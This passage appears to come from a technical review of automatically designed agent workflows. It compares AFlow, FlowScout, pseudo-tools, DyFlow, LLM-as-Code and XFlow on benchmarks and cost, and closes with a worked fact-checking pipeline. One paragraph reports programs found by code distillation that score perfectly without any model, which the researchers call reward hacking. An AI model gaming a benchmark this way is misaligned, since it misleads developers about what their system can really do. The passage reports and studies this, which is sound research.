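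They also calculated when the search pays for itself. Suppose the search costs C₀, and the new system then costs c per question and answers a share a correctly, while a hand-designed system costs c′ and answers a share a′ correctly. The new system becomes cheaper per correct answer after

n = C₀ / (a × c′/a′ − c)

questions. If the search costs $15, the hand-designed system costs 1 cent and is right 60% of the time, and the new one costs 1.1 cents and is right 72% of the time, this takes 15,000 questions. At 1.2 cents per question, the new system would never catch up. In El and colleagues' experiments, the break-even point was about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, and the search never paid for itself on the other two benchmarks. This measure ignores the harm done by wrong answers, so a developer for whom mistakes are expensive might accept the cost much sooner.

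### Tree search over whole workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the archive with a tree. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as T2Agent does, but each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow instead of a step in one investigation. The search runs once, before deployment, and produces a Python program.

AFlow searches over prompts and the code that connects the model calls, while the model and its temperature stay fixed. It can also use operators, which are ready-made combinations of calls, such as one that reviews and revises a draft or one that combines several answers. Each round has four stages:

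1. Selection: code picks one of the best workflows so far or the blank starting template.
2. Expansion: Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads the workflow, its logs and the results of earlier changes to it, then makes one change.
3. Evaluation: code runs the new workflow five times on validation questions.
4. Backpropagation: code records the change, and whether it helped, with the parent workflow.

The probability of selecting workflow i, with score sᵢ, is

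P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) × exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where n is the number of candidates, s_max is the best score, λ is 0.2 and α is 0.4. The first term gives every candidate some chance, and the second favors high scores. If three candidates score 90, 88 and 80, their probabilities are about 0.61, 0.31 and 0.08. Anyone reimplementing the formula should note that it depends on the scale of the scores. With 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, each candidate would have a probability of about one third.

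A record of failed changes is useful because plausible changes often fail. In a workflow search on grade-school math problems, Claude added a step that reviewed answers and changed them without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. In another change, the model rephrased each problem but focused too much on discounts.

With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks covering question answering, math and programming. Calling the model directly averaged 72.8, and the best hand-designed method, a vote over five chain-of-thought answers, averaged 76.0. ADAS averaged 67.2, below the direct call, but Zhang and colleagues, who developed AFlow, ran ADAS themselves and may not have set it up as well as its own developers would have.

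The best workflow also depends on the model. On a set of programming problems, the workflow that AFlow found using GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with that model. The one it found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored only 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini, slightly below the vote. A developer who changes the model may have to search again. This would be a modest expense for a widely used system, since a 20-round AFlow search cost about $44 in *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025).

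Later systems have changed what the search can combine. *A^2Flow* (2025) makes the operators adaptive. *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more serious gap, which is that every node in an AFlow workflow is a model call. If a task needs live weather data, a model may make it up.

FlowScout finds the most common pattern of tool calls in logs of completed tasks, including branches and repeats, and turns each call into an open slot. It adds a planning call at the start and a call that writes the answer at the end. It then improves this workflow by tree search, running each version with real tools. When the finished workflow runs, the code fixes the order of the slots and the model picks the tool for each one.

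Hao and colleagues tested it on finance, sports, travel and weather tasks. They report that it scored at least 93% higher, in relative terms, for correct tool calls than ReAct, AFlow and a simple process-mining method, and at least 18% higher for the quality of its final answers. Relative to the average score, its results varied 62% less between runs than ReAct's and 28% less than AFlow's. Running its workflows cost at least 24% more than running ReAct or AFlow.

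The tool-call score for a task is the number of calls that match a reference log in the same order, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If the log has calls A, B, C and the system makes calls A, C, D, B, at most two match in order, so the score is 2/4. A system loses points if it solves the task by another valid route. FlowScout also has an advantage over ReAct on this score because its search directly optimizes it. The smaller gain in answer quality is therefore a better guide to FlowScout's value.

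### Learning the tools and the workflow together

Kumar and colleagues' pseudo-tools make it possible to learn a workflow's steps as well as their order. Each pseudo-tool has a name, typed inputs and outputs, and a short description of its job. By default, a model does the job from those inputs alone, but a developer can replace that model with ordinary code, a cheaper model or an agent loop without changing the rest of the workflow.

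A model can derive pseudo-tools from recorded runs. It labels each reasoning step with a type of action, such as "verify suspect alibi", and merges labels that mean the same thing. Code keeps the five most frequent types, and the model writes an interface for each. On one medical task, this took about ten minutes and cost $0.30.

Some pseudo-tools can run without a model. In code distillation, a strong model receives examples of a pseudo-tool's inputs and outputs and writes several Python functions to replace it. A program tests the functions, keeps the best one and sends its failures back to the model for another round. A function can return nothing when it can't handle an input, and the workflow then makes the original model call instead. A wrong answer doesn't trigger this fallback, so Kumar and colleagues kept a function only if it rarely gave wrong answers on separate examples. With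 Claude Opus 4.6 writing the functions, at least one pseudo-tool had a function that passed this check in seven of 13 benchmarks.

The same method can write a whole workflow. In another method, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a workflow repeatedly. It receives the workflow's code, its failures, the cost of each step and the history of earlier edits, then rewrites the code or the descriptions of the pseudo-tools. The system keeps the edit if it raises accuracy on the training examples, or if training accuracy is unchanged and accuracy on a separate evaluation set rises. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

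The next table compares hand-built workflows with two workflows learned by repeated editing. Each learned workflow started from a set of pseudo-tools, and a model wrote the first draft.

| Task | Hand-built workflow | Learned, with hand-built tools | Learned, with learned tools | Model cost of the last version, per 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR murder mysteries | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.54 | $0.21 |
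| MuSR object locations | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.71 | $0.70 |
| MuSR team assignments | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $1.03 |
| Meeting planning | 0.37 | 0.75 | 1.00 | $0.00 |
| Trip planning | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | $0.00 |
| Basketball contract rules | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.74 | $1.44 |
| Medical formulas | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | $0.55 |
| Medical scoring rules | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | $0.47 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 | $0.55 |

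Two tasks, meeting planning and trip planning, account for 82% of the rise from 0.55 to 0.76. On both, the best learned version is a Python program that makes no model calls. It extracts facts from the question with text patterns and searches for a solution. On the other six tasks, the average rises only from 0.63 to 0.68.

Kumar and colleagues found such programs on three tasks, including the basketball task, where code distillation produced a program that scored 1.00 without calling a model. They describe this as reward hacking but note that most of the programs worked well on new examples. The programs are evidence that these tasks didn't need a language model, not that a model can design good workflows of model calls. If real requests look like the benchmark's, a program that is always right and has no model costs is the best possible result, but its text patterns could fail on a request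 in unusual wording.

The researchers saw no such programs on the three MuSR tasks, which involve reasoning about short stories. The hand-built workflows averaged 0.62 on these tasks. The version with the best overall average scored 0.68, gaining 13 points on object locations and 19 on team assignments but losing 14 on murder mysteries. The learned workflow with hand-built tools gained on all three tasks and averaged 0.73.

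Even these gains are probably overestimates. The scores for the learned workflows are the best of five iterations on the evaluation examples, so the same examples were used to choose the workflow and to score it. The scores for the hand-built workflows come from separate test examples, which may be harder. In a related set of runs, the hand-built trip planner scored 50% on the evaluation examples and 21% on the test examples.

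Kumar and colleagues also tested some learned workflows on 50 new questions per task. On team assignments, a learned workflow fell from 76% on the validation questions to 70% on the new ones with DeepSeek-V3.1. The hand-built workflow had scored 61% with the same model. The nine-point lead is encouraging but not conclusive with so few questions. On object locations, a learned workflow scored 78% with each of two other models, so that result isn't directly comparable with the hand-built workflow's 58%. Kumar and colleagues report no such test for murder mysteries.

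### A new plan for each input or each stage

A workflow written for a whole class of tasks applies the same steps to easy and hard inputs. Planning separately for each input avoids this, but the plan still can't be changed based on what the steps return. Kumar and colleagues tested a version that wrote a complete program for each question, and it scored below ReAct on average.

*DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plans one stage at a time. A model called the designer receives a summary of the work so far, sets a subgoal and draws up a small graph of operations, such as generating an answer or reviewing one. Each operation has its own instructions and a list of the earlier results it needs. A second model, the executor, carries out the operations and saves their outputs. The designer then plans the next stage, goes back to fix an error or stops.

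On a math problem, for example, the first stage might write a solution and review it. If the review finds an arithmetic error, the designer can plan a stage that recalculates only that part. A fixed plan could include a correction step, but its author would have to decide in advance what the step should correct. DyFlow differs from ReAct mainly in planning a group of actions at a time instead of picking one.

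The executor is Phi-4, an open Microsoft model that needs no further training. The designer is another copy of Phi-4, which Wang and colleagues first trained on successful plans by GPT-4.1. They then had it plan for the executor and trained it further on the results, labeling every stage of a run good if the run succeeded and bad if it failed. This signal is crude because a failed run can contain good stages, but judging each stage separately would have been unreliable.

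The table gives accuracy with Phi-4 as the executor. The designer's training included examples from the benchmarks in the first three columns, but none from SocialMaze or HumanEval. MaAS picks a design for each question before it starts.

| System | PubMedQA (medicine) | MATH | LiveBench (logic) | SocialMaze (social reasoning) | HumanEval (programming) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 67.3% | 66.8% | 40.0% | 6.5% | 86.6% | 53.4% |
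| ADAS | 67.3% | 66.8% | 39.3% | 6.1% | 85.4% | 53.0% |
| AFlow | 69.7% | 74.0% | 43.3% | 11.5% | 89.0% | 57.5% |
| MaAS | 69.3% | 73.6% | 44.0% | 13.4% | 88.4% | 57.7% |
| DyFlow | 72.9% | 76.4% | 48.7% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 61.4% |

MaAS, which chooses a design for each question, scored only 0.2 points higher on average than AFlow, which uses a single workflow per benchmark. DyFlow beat both on all five benchmarks, including the two that its designer model wasn't trained on. ADAS again failed to beat direct prompting, which supports the poor result that Zhang and colleagues reported for it.

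When the designer had to plan the whole solution in one stage, the average fell to 56.5%, slightly below AFlow's. Replanning therefore seems to account for about five of DyFlow's eight points over direct prompting. This estimate may be too high, because the designer had been trained to plan in stages and might have written better one-stage plans if it had been trained on those. The benchmarks are all reasoning or programming problems, so they don't test how well DyFlow recovers from a failed web search or a broken tool.

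### Code that keeps control

Some developers instead have code, not the model, decide the order of steps. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-as-Code* that loops, branches and stopping rules belong in a program, which should call a model only for judgment or writing. Their example is a report on eight web pages. A model running the task itself might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early, whereas a three-line loop visits each page exactly once and calls the model to summarize it.

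They also limit the input to each call. A function receives the full context of the functions that called it, but only summaries of those that have already finished. The input therefore grows with the depth of nested calls instead of the number of steps taken. However, a summary may omit a detail that a later step needs.

Qi and colleagues say that a stronger model can reduce control-flow errors but can't rule them out. This is correct for steps that the program fixes completely. But their design also lets a program ask the model which stage should come next and branch on the answer, and the code then guarantees only that the path stays within the listed options. For an open-ended task, such as looking for security problems, they run a loop in which the model chooses each step and the program sets the maximum number of steps.

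A system of this kind was tested on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated computer. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a limit of 15 steps, while the same model's result on the public leaderboard was obtained with a limit of 100.

| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard | LLM-as-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| Several applications | 60.2% | 80.0% |
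| Operating system | 91.7% | 100.0% |

Qi and colleagues also compare their overall score of 86.8% with a best leaderboard score of 80.4%. The leaderboard's overall scores probably cover the whole benchmark, since no single weighting of the three categories reproduces them, so it is better to compare scores within each category. Their system has a large lead there, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the loop into code, because they built the system for these three categories and didn't test an agent loop with the same tools and instructions. They accept that a model-run loop may be better for tasks with no known structure, such as open-ended research.

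*XFlow* tested agents on customer-service tasks and showed them reaching the right result while breaking the rules. Its system controls what a model's output can change. A developer writes the workflow as a readable document with short blocks of code, and a compiler checks it before it runs. Each model output starts as a proposed value, which later steps can rely on only after code has checked its format and source and a person has given any required approval.

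In one example, the task was to find companies that spent more cash on investing than they earned from operations. Texas Instruments' accounts listed 1,253 for investing and 849 for operations. A system without XFlow counted the 1,253 as spending because it was the larger number, but a positive number in these accounts means that investing brought cash in. Li and colleagues wrote this rule as code, so the model only had to read the two numbers.

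In customer-service tests of two models in three domains, adding XFlow raised the share of runs that followed the rules in all six cases, by 3.5 to 36.3 points. The change in the share of completed tasks ranged from −2.3 to +4.1 points, with declines only in retail, for both models. Some of the gain in compliance is expected, since the coded rules and the compliance test presumably draw on the same written policies. On SWE-bench Verified, adding XFlow to mini-SWE-agent raised the success rate from 77.4% to 79.8%.

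Will Larson describes a much smaller case in *Building an internal agent*, an undated account of automation at the company Imprint. Engineers there posted code changes in a chat channel for review, and an agent marked those that colleagues had already merged. It worked well except that it sometimes marked an unmerged change, which defeated the purpose of the marks because reviewers then ignored that change.

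Larson's team added a setting that lets either the model or a Python script run a workflow. Scripts have the same tools and can call a model when needed. The team still starts every workflow with a model and rewrites it as code only if it is too slow or unreliable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. This evidence is one team's experience, without measurements, but the procedure is easy to copy, and developers can see from the model-run version which steps the script will need.

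### What each design gives up

| Design | Inspection | Cost | Unexpected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes one workflow for a class of tasks | A developer can read and test it before use, but it may contain hundreds of steps that no person designed | Search or editing comes first; later runs are fairly predictable | It has only the branches that the search produced |
| Model plans each input in advance | Code can check each plan, but people can't read them all | Extra planning for every input | The plan can fit the input but not surprising results |
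| Model replans during the run | The complete plan exists only afterward | It varies with the number of stages | The system can respond to results, using the operations it has |
| Code keeps control and calls a model for judgment | The order is readable; the judgments still need checking | A developer's time to write it; a known maximum if every loop has a limit | Cases without a branch need a fallback |

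### One agent loop inside a fixed sequence

A developer can combine these designs by fixing the steps that every case needs and using an agent loop only where the next step depends on earlier results. In the Lisbon flood photograph example, the image check and the search for earlier copies are fixed because every post needs them. An agent loop then chooses what to read, since that depends on the search results.

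| Step | Who controls it | Result for the Lisbon post |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the image detector and reverse image search | Code | No sign of synthesis; a copy from 2019 |
| 2. Write out the claimed place and time | Code chooses the step; model chooses the wording | Central Lisbon, this morning |
| 3. Find out where the picture comes from, using at most six tool calls | Model, inside an agent loop | The 2019 article, with its date, place, web address and a quoted sentence |
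| 4. Check the loop's answer | Code | The loop opened that page, the quoted sentence is on it, and its date is earlier than the post's |
| 5. Give a verdict | Code chooses the step; model chooses the verdict | Real photograph, false context |

If the loop reaches its limit without an answer, or the answer fails the check, code runs the loop once more and includes the reason for the failure. If that also fails, the post goes to a human reviewer with the results of step 1.

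The Lisbon post takes four model calls: one for the claim, two in the loop and one for the verdict. The maximum is 16, because each run of the loop can make six tool calls and then needs one more model call to answer. The developer knows this limit before the system runs. Unlike a pure agent loop, the system can't skip the image detector, even if a misleading web page influences the model in step 3.

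The check in step 4 catches an invented source or quotation, but not a real sentence that describes a different picture in the same article. It can also reject a good answer, for example if the model changes one word of the quotation, and the system then runs again unnecessarily.

A genuine photograph taken this morning causes a more serious problem. It has no earlier copy, so the loop can't supply the date and source that the check requires, and every such post would go to a reviewer. The developer has to allow "no earlier copy found" as an answer. Code can then check that the loop ran the necessary searches, but it can't confirm that no earlier copy exists.
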